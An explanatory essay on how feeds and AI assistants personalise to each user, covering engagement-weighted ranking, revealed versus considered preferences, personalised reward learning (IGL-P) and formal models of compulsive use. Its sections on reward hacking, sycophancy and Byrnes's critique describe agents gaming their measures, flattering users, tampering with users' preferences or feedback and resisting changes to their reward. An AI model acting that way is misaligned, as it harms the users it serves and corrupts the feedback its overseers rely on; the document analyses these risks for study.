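# Systems that adapt to each user in real time, and the gap between what users want and what serves them

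## How real-time personalisation works and what its signals leave out

A personalised system uses what it has recorded about each person to decide what to show them or how to answer them. Social media feeds, video and music services, online shops and AI assistants all do this. Engineers call the software that picks items for a feed a recommender system. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great many examples, and it can adapt the content and tone of its answers. In real-time personalisation, the system adjusts during use, so what a person does in one minute affects what they get in the next few.

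Designers steer these systems with a reward, a number the system learns to maximise. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show or say in a given situation. On social media the reward usually comes from engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a more civil public debate, but these goals don't help software decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because the system can record whether the person reacted to each post.

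Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them, is what matters to the user, but no server log records it, and researchers who study it each have to choose their own measure. Engagement is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of welfare, which is harder to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written partly by people who build large recommenders, defines engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Whether it does correlate, and for whom, is an empirical question.

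### The adaptive loop

Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, describe personalisation as a repeated cycle of learning about a person, matching content to them and measuring the result. In a modern feed the cycle has five steps:

1. The system observes the user: whom they follow, what they did recently, what it has already shown them.
2. It predicts how they would react to each item it could show.
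3. It chooses, mostly by ranking the items on those predictions.
4. It records what the user does.
5. It updates, so that the next predictions take the new reaction into account.

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because in August 2026 it published much of the code behind its default "For You" feed, along with the numbers the code uses. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company withheld some parts, including the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. When a user opens the app, one component fetches recent posts from accounts they follow and another searches the rest of the site for posts that look promising for them. Together they gather a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the code prepared with AI help. A neural network then makes about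 sixty predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link, muting its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by their totals. It keeps the top 50, and 35 of those reach the screen.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language news report, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link, against −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply the chance that *this particular viewer* will do something, not the number of people who have already done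 it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would have no effect on the ranking.

After computing the sum, the code makes a few adjustments. It marks down repeated posts by one author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and spreads out similar posts. It can also lift a little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position. This last adjustment is a form of exploration, which gives up a little predicted engagement now to gather information about new posts and about tastes the user has not yet had a chance to show. A system that showed only posts predicted to do well would not get this information.

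The updating step works in two ways, which run at different speeds. In the first, the model stays the same, but its predictions change because the user's latest like or reply is added to the list of recent actions it takes as input. In the second, the company trains the model further on fresh reactions, which changes its parameters and so its predictions for every user. Doing this repeatedly from live use, instead of training once on stored data, is called online learning. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a recommender that ByteDance built and runs in production, reports that the model performs best when the live service receives newly learned parameters as often as possible. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to update faster, at least where they judge the system by the quality of its predictions.

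### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "personalised" for three arrangements that differ in what actually varies from user to user.

Most feeds use the same reward for everyone, with a policy that treats users differently. On X, the published weights are the same for all users, apart from experiments, and only the predicted probabilities are personal. These predictions can respond to a user's actions within seconds to minutes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X keeps a user's scored posts for 180 seconds, so a refresh within three minutes can return much the same feed, while a later one scores posts again using the user's latest actions. Retraining is slower, on a timescale of minutes to days depending on the platform.

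A personalised reward is a reward function that differs between users. One person's might give a high score to short, blunt answers and another's to long, gentle ones. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "personalisation" for adapting a model and its reward function to one user's feedback, and counts adapting a model to a subject area as customisation. The delay before the model adapts depends on how quickly the user gives feedback. In ordinary use this probably means days or weeks, although some methods that learn a reward for each user need only a handful of answers.

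An assistant with memory stores notes about the user (vegetarian, works nights, dislikes long answers), and software adds them to the text that the model reads before it replies. The assistant's reward and parameters don't change. Kirk and colleagues call this knowledge personalisation, and in 2023 they wrote that personalised models had not yet reached public products such as ChatGPT. Memory has since become a common feature of consumer assistants. A new note can affect the next reply and continue to affect replies for months.

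Bad shared weights in a feed affect everyone, and an engineer can change them in a configuration file. An error in one person's reward may affect only that person, which makes it much harder for an outsider to find. Memory can cause problems in combination with what a model learned in training. If the model learned that people give good ratings to answers that agree with them, it can use notes on a user's opinions to work out which answers that user would agree with. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction or doubt is called for.

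### A worked example

In this invented example, a feed weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10, and uses no other signals. It must rank two posts for a user called Ana.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| A provocative post | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.52 |
| The same kind of post, after Ana's angry reply | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.82 |

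Ana is five times as likely to like the photo, but the provocative post still ranks higher. She sees it, loses her temper and replies. The system records the reply but not her anger. Its estimate that she will reply to posts of this kind rises from 0.05 to 0.08, so the next one scores 0.82, four times the photo's score. Nobody at the company decided to make Ana angry, and every prediction in the table may be accurate.

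But the ranking depends on the weight *w* that people chose to give a reply. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and the provocative post scores 0.02 + 0.05*w*, so they are equal at *w* = 2 and the photo ranks first below that. After the angry reply, the crossing point drops to about 1.14, so the photo now ranks first only if a reply counts for at most slightly more than a like. No amount of data on Ana can settle what *w* should be, because *w* expresses how much a reply is worth.

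Real platforms have weighted replies and likes very differently. X's 2026 weights count a reply 10 times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the example. In 2023 the ratio was 54 to 1, with a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half of one, according to figures from Twitter's first code release reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics). Narayanan noted at the time, in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that Twitter stored the formula separately from the code because staff needed to adjust it so often.

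Real feeds also use negative feedback, which the example leaves out. With X's weights for likes and replies, the photo scores 0.10 and the provocative post 0.26. But "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, so the provocative post would lose its lead if Ana were just 0.4 percentage points more likely to tap that button on it than on the photo. Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people train the feed not to show what they don't want. This is a strong safeguard for users who press the button, but it does little for someone who replies in anger and never presses it.

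### What "want" can mean

Did Ana get what she wanted? There are at least four things the question could mean, and they need not have the same answer.

The *choice of the moment* is what she did, which was to reply. Treating it as evidence of what she wants relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Such choices are the easiest evidence to collect, and feeds use them most.

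The *rating given afterwards* is what she would say about the post an hour later, perhaps on a scale of one to five. Some services once based their recommendations on such ratings. Netflix aimed to suggest films that a user would probably rate highly, and in 2006 it offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of those ratings, before moving to a more complex approach. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) says that industry has largely abandoned systems that use stated ratings because they were worse at predicting behaviour. This is a fair finding about prediction, but it would be circular to conclude from it that ratings tell us less about what people want, because the systems were judged by how well they predicted behaviour.

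Ana's *stated preference* is what she says she would like the feed to contain, such as more posts from friends and fewer political rows. It can conflict with what the ranking delivers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. But stated preferences are hard to turn into a ranking formula. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which looks at young adults, notes that little is known about how people weigh one value against another when they describe their ideal news feed. Ana may want calm and also want to know what her opponents think, and the formula has to specify how much each counts relative to the other.

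Her *considered preference* is what she would want on reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines this as the choice a person would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. It could differ from all the others. On reflection, Ana might decide that she ought to read people she disagrees with, though not at midnight or in the form of insults. Nobody observes a considered preference directly. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) presents this problem as a dialogue between designers at a fictional company who keep looking for a metric of what users "really" want. It suggests designs that help users reflect on their own desires, and letting users choose between ranking algorithms. Like a tap, picking an algorithm is a choice, but people make it less often and with more thought.

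### Four ways the signal departs from the good

**Impulse.** People do things in the moment that they would rather not do. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give the examples of replying to an item out of anger and watching addictive videos out of temptation. Passive signals are especially likely to pick up impulses, because people can slow down to look at something without deciding to. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula apparently left out how long a user lingers on a post, since counting it amplifies things people gawp at but would never endorse. X's 2026 code does count it, at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. How much this matters depends on how long people look, which for most posts will be a few seconds.

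People can choose calmly and still choose badly because they misjudge an item or don't know what else is available. Milli and colleagues mention clicking on an item only to find out more about it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* observes that many users deplore the heated tone of online debate but engage with outrage anyway, in part because they may underestimate its cumulative harm to them. Sometimes the system misjudges what the user wants. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash* (2026), the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old whose feed filled up with school proms every time she refreshed it. She had presumably looked at some prom posts, but she wanted to see something else.

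**Change in the user.** Greene and colleagues note that research on personalisation typically treats a person's preferences as stable and well defined, and pays little attention to how the technology might alter them. If what people see affects what they come to like, the system is partly measuring its own influence. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system's own choices. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a simulation in which some recommenders moved users towards tastes that produced more engagement without more actual value. This shows that such shifts can happen under the simulation's assumptions about how tastes change, but not that they happen to real people. Some shifts are also harmless, as when a feed leads someone to jazz, but a user led to jazz and a user led to outrage both look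 satisfied afterwards.

**Effects on others.** A choice that is good for the person who makes it may have an externality, which is a good or bad effect on someone else. Ana's reply might give her some satisfaction and spoil the recipient's evening. Larger effects work through the people who produce posts. Narayanan cites research in which US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Kirk and colleagues see the same pattern in personalised language models, which could make society more polarised by reinforcing each user's biases. They also list a positive externality, which is that assistants could raise overall productivity by making individuals more efficient. The feed registers very little of this because no single user selects or declines a healthy public debate.

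A perfect measure of each user's considered preferences would correct for impulse and error, and perhaps for some of the change in the user. But it would leave externalities in place wherever people, on full reflection, still put themselves first.

### Goodhart's law and the defence of revealed preference

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, said in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In personalisation, this happens in two ways.

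One problem comes from selecting posts by engagement. Suppose a post's engagement, *E*, is the sum of its value to the user, *V*, and a part unrelated to value, *N*, which comes from things like anger, curiosity and autoplay. Ranking thousands of posts by *E* and keeping the top few favours posts with a high *V*, but also posts with a high *N*. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero and equal spread, then on average half of a top post's score is value. This is tolerable because stricter selection still finds better posts. The result is worse if *N* has a longer tail than *V*, meaning that a few posts provoke enormous reactions for reasons unrelated to value. Those posts then fill the top of the ranking, and they may be no more valuable to the user than posts picked at random. The harm therefore depends on how *N* is distributed, and a weak correlation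 between engagement and value across ordinary posts is less worrying than a breakdown among the extreme ones.

The other mechanism is adaptation to the measure. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders exploited this with misleading or sexualised thumbnails, which spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by predicted watch time. When a learning system exploits a weakness in its measure, this is called reward hacking. The system scores well on its reward in a way its designers did not intend. A sycophantic assistant is an example if its designers meant high ratings to indicate good answers and it gets them by flattery.

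Defenders of revealed preference accept that choices are imperfect evidence but argue, in a tradition that goes back to the economics of Paul Samuelson in the 1930s, that they are the best evidence available. Ana gives up ten minutes to read a thread, whereas she gives up nothing by telling a survey that she would prefer documentaries, and people tend to give surveys answers that reflect well on them. She also knows things about her own life that no designer does. An hour of silly videos after a night shift may be just what she needs, and a company that overrode her choice "for her own good" would in practice be replacing her tastes with those of its staff. If she regrets her evenings on the app, she can stop coming back, so months of return visits are better evidence of her settled judgement than a single click.

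Recommendation algorithms have real benefits that are easy to overlook. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has co-written a book on algorithmic harm, told the Harvard Gazette that he likes them. He is grateful to hear of a new book on constitutional law and doesn't want to see posts about hockey or Beethoven, which many other people enjoy. He objects to systems that exploit people's lack of information or their behavioural biases, and proposes a legal right not to be manipulated in those cases.

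The argument is most convincing for a choice like Sunstein's book, where the buyer knows what he is getting, has time to think, wanted such things before any algorithm suggested them and bears the cost himself. It is much less convincing for Ana's reply. The point about return visits is also weaker than it looks for a service that all her friends use, because leaving means losing touch with them, and she may stay only because that would be worse.

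Still, the defenders are right that a flaw in one signal does not make another signal better. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but the change may also have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

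## Fitting the reward itself to each user

The feed in Ana's example used the same weights for everyone, which is a problem if people use the same signals differently. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates this with a dog that wags its tail because dinner has arrived and a cat that wags its tail because dinner is the wrong kind. A system that gave tail-wagging a fixed positive weight would work for the dog but keep giving the cat food it dislikes.

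Users also differ in how they give feedback. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite one study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. Clicks can also mislead about what a single user likes. In a study of online news, readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Microsoft Research, where some of the team worked, points out that a system that rewards clicks puts older adults at a disadvantage, because they click on clickbait more often and will therefore get more of it than other people.

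A company could study each type of user and write a separate formula for each, but this is expensive and the formulas go out of date as habits change. It could instead learn a personalised reward from users' reactions.

### How IGL-P infers satisfaction

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) introduced a setting in which a system sees reactions but no reward, and must work out which reactions indicate that it did well. Early methods assumed that everyone communicates in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues dropped this assumption in their personalised version, IGL-P.

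Call the user *x*, the item shown *a*, the reaction *y* and the user's hidden satisfaction *r*. Satisfaction is 1 if the user is pleased, 0 if they are indifferent or not paying attention, and −1 if they are displeased. The system never sees *r*. To infer it, IGL-P relies on four assumptions:

- A given user expresses pleasure, indifference and displeasure in the same way for all content.
- If the system picked items at random, the user would be indifferent more than half the time.
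- Each reaction by a given user comes from only one of the three states.
- Some reaction, such as a dislike, never comes from a pleased user and sometimes comes from a displeased one.

The system then trains a model to guess which item the user saw, given only the user and the reaction. Under the first assumption, a reaction can help with this guess only if the user's satisfaction depends on the item. So when a reaction more than doubles the probability that the user saw a particular item, *P*(*a* | *y*, *x*) > 2*P*(*a* | *x*), the system concludes that the user was not indifferent.

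The factor of two follows from Bayes' rule. For a reaction that comes from indifference,

*P*(*a* | *y*, *x*) = *P*(*r* = 0 | *a*, *x*) × *P*(*a* | *x*) / *P*(*r* = 0 | *x*).

The numerator is at most *P*(*a* | *x*), and the second assumption makes the denominator more than one half, so an indifferent reaction can at most double the probability.

Suppose a service shows Ben posts on ten topics at random, each with probability 0.1. He copies the link whenever a post is about chess, and out of habit he clicks on posts about the other nine topics, at the same rate for each. After a click, each of those nine topics has a probability of 0.11, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so the system scores the click 0. A copied link makes chess certain, so it counts. If another user clicks only on gardening posts, the system counts her clicks but not Ben's, although nobody specified what a click means.

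This procedure finds strong reactions but does not tell good ones from bad ones. An earlier version with only two states, pleased and not pleased, treated every distinctive reaction as good. In AIhub's example, a dog shakes with fear at a lawnmower, and a two-state system would respond by bringing out the lawnmower again. The three-state version therefore uses the dislike button, scoring a distinctive reaction 1 if there is no dislike and −1/α if there is one, where α is the share of bad experiences that the designers expect users to mark with a dislike.

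With α at 0.2, a dislike scores −5. The four-fifths of bad experiences that users don't mark score +1 by mistake, so a bad item averages 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, only slightly worse than indifference. If users actually marked only one bad experience in ten, the same scores would average +0.4, and the system would recommend more of what they dislike. Maghakian and colleagues found in simulations that rarer dislikes slowed learning but didn't prevent it. Judging by this arithmetic, though, designers need a fairly good estimate of how often people press the button.

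### What the tests of IGL-P found

The team tested IGL-P on data from a Microsoft service with hundreds of millions of users, which Microsoft Research identifies as the image recommender Windows Spotlight. In the table, the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand, has a value of 1. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Version of IGL-P | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
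| Three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| Two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-state version produced about a third more dislikes, as expected from the lawnmower example. The three-state version did about as well as the existing system, and the data are compatible with anything from 25% fewer dislikes to 27% more. Microsoft Research writes that IGL-P "outperforms" the hand-made reward, but these figures don't support that, and the paper's own caption calls the two equivalent. Matching the hand-made reward is still useful, because it had taken years of trial and error, according to AIhub.

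IGL-P did better against a system that rewarded only clicks. In data from a different period, it had about 30% fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than that system. These are still counts of reactions, and nobody asked the users how satisfied they were.

The team also simulated a Facebook news feed using posts from May to November 2016 by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. They compared IGL-P with two rewards modelled on Facebook's past formulas. One favoured emoji reactions, which Facebook had once valued at five times a like, and the other favoured comments. Rewarding comments worked for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and the *Times*. Rewarding emoji maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who often used emoji to complain. IGL-P served all five groups about equally well.

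This shows how a fixed formula can fail some groups, but it is weak evidence about real readers. The researchers estimated each group's "true" satisfaction from the posts' overall reaction counts, then generated reactions that depended only on the group and its satisfaction. The simulated readers therefore fit IGL-P's first assumption by design. IGL-P also treated an angry emoji from any reader as a sign of a bad experience, although a reader might tap it because the news is infuriating and still be glad to have read the article.

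The rewards were also less personal than the name implies. In the team's experiments, each user gave feedback only once, so the system had to learn from people with similar recorded features. In the Facebook simulation, it distinguished only five kinds of reader.

Ana would also violate the first assumption. If she replies affectionately to friends and angrily to strangers, the same reaction from her has opposite meanings depending on the post. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can depend on content, but say the problem becomes intractable if that dependence can take any form.

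### Reward models for individual users of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants usually show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices. The standard formula, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ as σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *x* is now the request, *r* the model's score for an answer, and σ a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

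If everyone shares one *r*, opposite tastes cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model scores both answers about the same and satisfies neither user. If 70% of people instead prefer the formal answer, its score is about 0.85 higher, and a system that picks the top score always gives the other 30% the style they like less.

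Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, add that developers have typically relied on fewer than 100 people for this feedback. They mention a system that gave mainly Western answers when someone asked what a wedding looks like. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that notes in the prompt won't fix this on their own, because they can change a model's tone but can't easily change how it reasons. It recommends prompts for immediate context and training for long-term preferences.

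A personalised reward model replaces *r* with *r*ᵤ, fitted to user *u*'s own choices. One person supplies few choices, so the methods also use other people's. One approach learns a set of scoring functions that all users share, perhaps one for brevity and one for formality, and then learns only how much weight each user gives them. *P-GenRM* (2026) reviews other approaches, including mixtures of typical users and written descriptions of a user inferred from past choices. Its own method uses a language model as the judge and draws on the preferences of similar users, which probably helps with new users. Kirk and colleagues warn, however, that this kind of borrowing can amount to profiling people without their consent.

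Even with borrowing, users have to put in some effort. One test in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 50 comparisons from each new user, which is more than most people would volunteer. Kirk and colleagues point out that minority communities may need the most personalisation and so may have to put in the most effort.

So far, reward models are not very good at judging answers by a particular user's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested them on this in three areas: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate in all three, although near-perfect accuracy was possible. Larger models were not reliably better.

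*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared reward models' scores with people's ratings of personalised answers. The rank correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The reward models were small, but stronger general models, including GPT-5.4, did about as well when used as judges. The raters were rating on behalf of other people, and they agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any model could match their ratings.

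With a correlation of 0.3, picking the top-scoring answer from a batch achieves about 30% of the improvement that a perfect judge would, assuming scores and ratings follow bell curves. Further training against the same score would risk reward hacking.

### Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), want agents to learn from measured consequences, which they call "grounded" signals. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that today's language models mostly learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Grounded signals could include exam results, heart rate or a user's report on whether a cake was tasty.

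In the proposed design, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. The user sets the goal. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return the user's exam results. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals.

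Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the current reward. At the top level, the system adjusts the reward so that the resulting behaviour gets better feedback from the user. The agent can then learn a lot from a little feedback, because it doesn't need a human opinion on every step.

This approach can guard against impulse better than feeds do. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years and accept steps that are unpleasant at first, and a Spanish exam measures learning much better than time spent on an app does. But their possible signals also include likes, visits and profit, so the benefit depends on which signals the network ends up using. The proposal is a sketch, and they report no experiment on it.

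### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motives, argued in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), that a sufficiently capable agent could score better on "improve my fitness" by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could then gain by forcing the user to give positive feedback, or by changing the user so that they give more of it.

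In the two-level design, as Byrnes understands it, the user's feedback selects one reward from a large space of possible ones. He thinks every reward in that space would lead a powerful agent to behave badly. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent then has a direct reason to influence the feedback.

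The claim about incentives is sound, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) had already studied it formally. An agent that learns its reward from a person while acting to maximise that reward has an incentive to influence the person's feedback. The paper calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. A weaker condition, *unriggable*, requires only that the agent's actions not change the learned reward on average, which still permits some manipulation. Silver and Sutton's proposal appears to meet neither condition, since an agent that talks its user into being satisfied would change that average.

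Separating the two levels might weaken the incentive to court good feedback. An agent that pursued only its current reward, and ignored how feedback would change that reward, would have no such incentive. But it could still cheat on the step counter. If flattery raised satisfaction, the top level would also favour any reward that happened to produce it, even though the agent had never planned to flatter anyone. An agent that did foresee changes to its reward might try to prevent them.

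Whether an agent can get a higher reward by influencing its user also depends on how far ahead it plans. A fitness coach that trains its user honestly might get a weekly rating of 5 for ten weeks, while the user is sore, and 9 after that. A coach that praises missed sessions might get 7 every week. The flattering coach leads by 70 to 50 after ten weeks, the totals are equal at twenty, and the honest coach leads from then on. So a long horizon can favour real help. But it also gives a coach time to train the user well *and* persuade them to expect less, and that coach might score higher than either of the other two.

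Silver had already given an answer on a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that if a system told to make paperclips began to cause distress, it would notice people's distress signals and change course, but he did not claim to have the full solution. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* similarly compares the process to people adjusting the goals they set for one another when someone games them, and says there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This is a good answer for mistakes that users notice and can still correct. It is less convincing for an agent that can suppress the distress signals, and it doesn't help users whose standards have slipped so gradually that they feel no distress. Sutton and Byrnes also exchanged replies on X.

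One reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, and so would have the tools in time. Byrnes answered that he expected ordinary debugging to keep working for models like OpenAI's o3, but was worried about future agents that depend much more on reinforcement learning. He predicts that those agents would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die. This claim is much stronger than the one about feedback and needs further premises about how such agents acquire motives. Someone can reject it and still expect a personalised assistant to drift towards pleasing its user.

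In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes part of the danger to programmers writing these agents' rewards in code, which can't express what people mean as well as ordinary language can. A language model that judges answers, like the one in *P-GenRM*, avoids some of this problem because it can take a user's wishes in words. But a judge whose scores correlate with human ratings at 0.3 makes many errors that an agent can exploit.

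### Impulse, influence and other people

Personalising the reward can correct a misreading of behaviour, as when a system learns that a particular user clicks out of habit. This would be most useful for the people whom fixed weights harm most, such as older people who get too much clickbait.

Fitting the reward to each user does much less to address impulse. IGL-P identifies successes by reactions that depend strongly on the item, and a man who can't stop watching gambling clips at two in the morning reacts to them very distinctively. Unless he presses dislike, the system scores each clip as a success. Silver and Sutton's agent might detect his lost sleep, but only if he had asked for help with something that sleep affects. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that a model fitted to an individual will produce results the person would endorse on reflection, particularly if it learns from implicit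 signals.

IGL-P also leaves out the system's influence on its users. It models users as draws from a fixed population, so it cannot represent a change in their preferences. If a feed gives someone a liking for outrage, a reward fitted to that person will come to reflect it. IGL-P at least chooses one item at a time, without planning for what the user will do later. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interactions with several steps and proves that the system's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks with experience. Planning over several steps is useful for tutoring or coaching, but it also makes user tampering possible, where a system learns to change users so that they yield more reward later. Researchers have produced user tampering in simulations, and companies including Cursor and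 Meta already retrain models on live use.

Fitting the reward to each user may even increase harm to other people. A shared reward model averages the views of many people, so if most of them dislike jokes that mock a minority, it gives those jokes a low score for everyone. A reward fitted to someone who enjoys the jokes gives them a high score, and the people they mock have no influence on that score. But averaging also penalises harmless, unusual tastes, which is a major reason for personalising the reward.

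## Formal models in which longer use can mean lower welfare

Even a reward fitted to one person is learned from what that person does, and people sometimes do things they would rather not. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what can follow from this on a platform that tries only to make its users better off. The platform can't observe how well off they are, so it looks at how long they stay. Its only mistake is to rely on revealed preference, assuming that longer sessions mean happier users.

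They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might decide that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Online platforms face a harder version of this problem because they choose from a vast and changing stock of content.

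### Two selves in one session

The model splits the user into two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a considered self that thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, after a distinction in psychology, though their argument doesn't depend on the psychological theory. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) does make the psychological claim, arguing that the behaviour that platforms record disproportionately reflects fast, emotional reactions.

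Suppose Ana opens a video feed. The model makes four assumptions about her session:

- While she is still interested, each video is worth *v* to her considered self on average.
- Each video also costs her *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.
- After each video, her considered self wants to go on with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and later videos are worth nothing to it.
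- After each video, her impulsive self starts the next one with probability *p*, before her considered self can intervene. She can leave only when this doesn't happen.

As long as her considered self wants more, the impulsive self makes no difference, because both want the next video. This part of the session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Once her considered self has had enough, she can leave immediately if the last video did not trigger the impulse. If it did, the session overruns. The average overrun is *p*/(1 − *p*) videos, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts gives

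average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Welfare here means the net gain to the considered self. The table compares three feeds with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Videos per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 − 1 = +4 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
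| More interesting | 0.5 | 0.944 | 18 + 1 = 19 | 9 − 1 = +8 |

Both changes to the feed lengthen the average session from 11 videos to 19. One leaves Ana worse off than if she had never opened the app, and the other doubles her gain. A company comparing only average session lengths would rate the two changes as equally successful, however many users it tested them on. A charity building a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for Ana's benefit would have the same difficulty if it could learn only from her behaviour.

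### Why users suddenly quit

In the full model, Ana's considered self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how much she will overrun on average. She would never choose a session worth −4, so the model sets both use and welfare to zero in that case. The middle row of the table applies to someone who underestimates the overrun or who never decided to visit, perhaps because a friend shared a video inside another app.

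If Ana does foresee the loss, she keeps coming as long as the expected loss from overrunning is smaller than the 5 she gains beforehand. With *W* = 1, *p*/(1 − *p*) must be below 5, so she quits once *p* passes 5/6, or about 0.83. If the company gradually makes the feed more compulsive, her sessions grow from 11 videos at *p* = 0.5 to 14 at 0.8 and 15 at the threshold, while her welfare falls from 4 to 1 to 0. Past the threshold she stops coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only *p* varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

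Users with this much foresight never end up worse off on average than if they had stayed away, so the harm to them is the benefit they miss. That loss can still be large. At *p* = 0.8, Ana gets +1 from 14 videos, whereas a feed that kept her watching for 14 videos by interesting her, with *p* still at 0.5, would give her +5.5.

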